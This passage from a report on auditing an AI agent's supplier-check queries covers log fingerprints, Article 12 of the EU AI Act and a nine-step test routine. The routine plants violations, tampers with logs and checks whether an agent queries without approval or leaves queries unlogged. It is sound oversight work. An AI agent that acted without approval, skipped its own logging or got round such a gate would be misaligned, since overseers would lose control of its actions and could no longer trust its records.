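The same technique helps with retention limits. The wholesaler can store a separate fingerprint for each field of the answer, each with its own random value. When the wholesaler deletes directors' names 90 days after a supplier leaves, as the sign-off record requires, it also deletes the random values for those names. An auditor can still verify the trading status and the date of the accounts, but nobody can recover the names by guessing.

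The privacy reviewer should decide these details before launch. If the wholesaler waits until a dispute, it may already have deleted evidence it needs or kept personal data for too long.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation.

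The article takes effect on the same dates as the rules on human oversight, which are 2 December 2027 for systems with a use listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I. It would normally not cover the ordinary supplier check either.

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't require exact arguments, an approver's name or a second record. A system could therefore comply and still leave an auditor unable to tell whether a manager had approved a particular query.

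According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a security vendor's guide, gives the same minimum for organisations that use these systems, under Article 26(6).

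If the supplier check became high-risk, keeping the log for six months could conflict with the wholesaler's 90-day limit on directors' names. The legal reviewer would have to decide whether data protection law required deleting the names earlier. Separate fingerprints for each field would at least let the wholesaler keep the rest of the log.

### A test routine for an auditor

Zhao and colleagues propose testing an audit method by planting known violations and then removing some of the evidence, but they have not yet run such a test. Combined with the experiments by Deng and Dai and their colleagues, the proposal suggests a practical routine. Before launch, the auditor would use a simulated records service, so that no confidential query leaves the company:

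1. Write down the claims to test, with the policy version, the records and the rule for each verdict. The operations director agrees to them before anyone sees a result.
2. Run 100 requests twice from the same starting point, with the manager approving in one run and refusing in the other. The simulated service's log should show one query for each approval and none for the refusals.
3. Repeat some approvals with complications. Restart the software while a request is waiting, approve two requests in one reply, and have the agent pass approved work to a subagent.
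4. Change something between the approval and the query. The auditor might withdraw the approval, raise the report's price from £36 to £55 or let the grant expire. The gate should stop every one of these queries.
5. Damage copies of the logs by removing an entry, inventing another and changing a company number, then sign the altered log again. The reconciliation software should find each change. If the auditor also removes the proxy's log, the correct verdict on whether the log is complete is "undecidable".

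After launch, the auditor works with real queries:

6. Have software reconcile the agent's log with the proxy's log every day, in both directions, and compare the monthly total of paid reports with the invoice.
7. Each month, choose 60 queries at random from the proxy's log and trace each one back to its grant and, where the policy required one, its approval. Choosing them from the agent's log would miss any query the agent had failed to record.
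8. Choose another 60 approvals from the authorisation server and trace each one forward to a query and a result, to find approved work that the agent never finished.
9. Repeat steps 2 to 5 whenever the wholesaler changes the model, the framework, the approval gate or the workflow.

If all 60 queries in step 7 have the right permission, the true rate of unauthorised queries is probably below 5%. A missing log is itself a fault, and the auditor should report it separately from queries that broke the policy.
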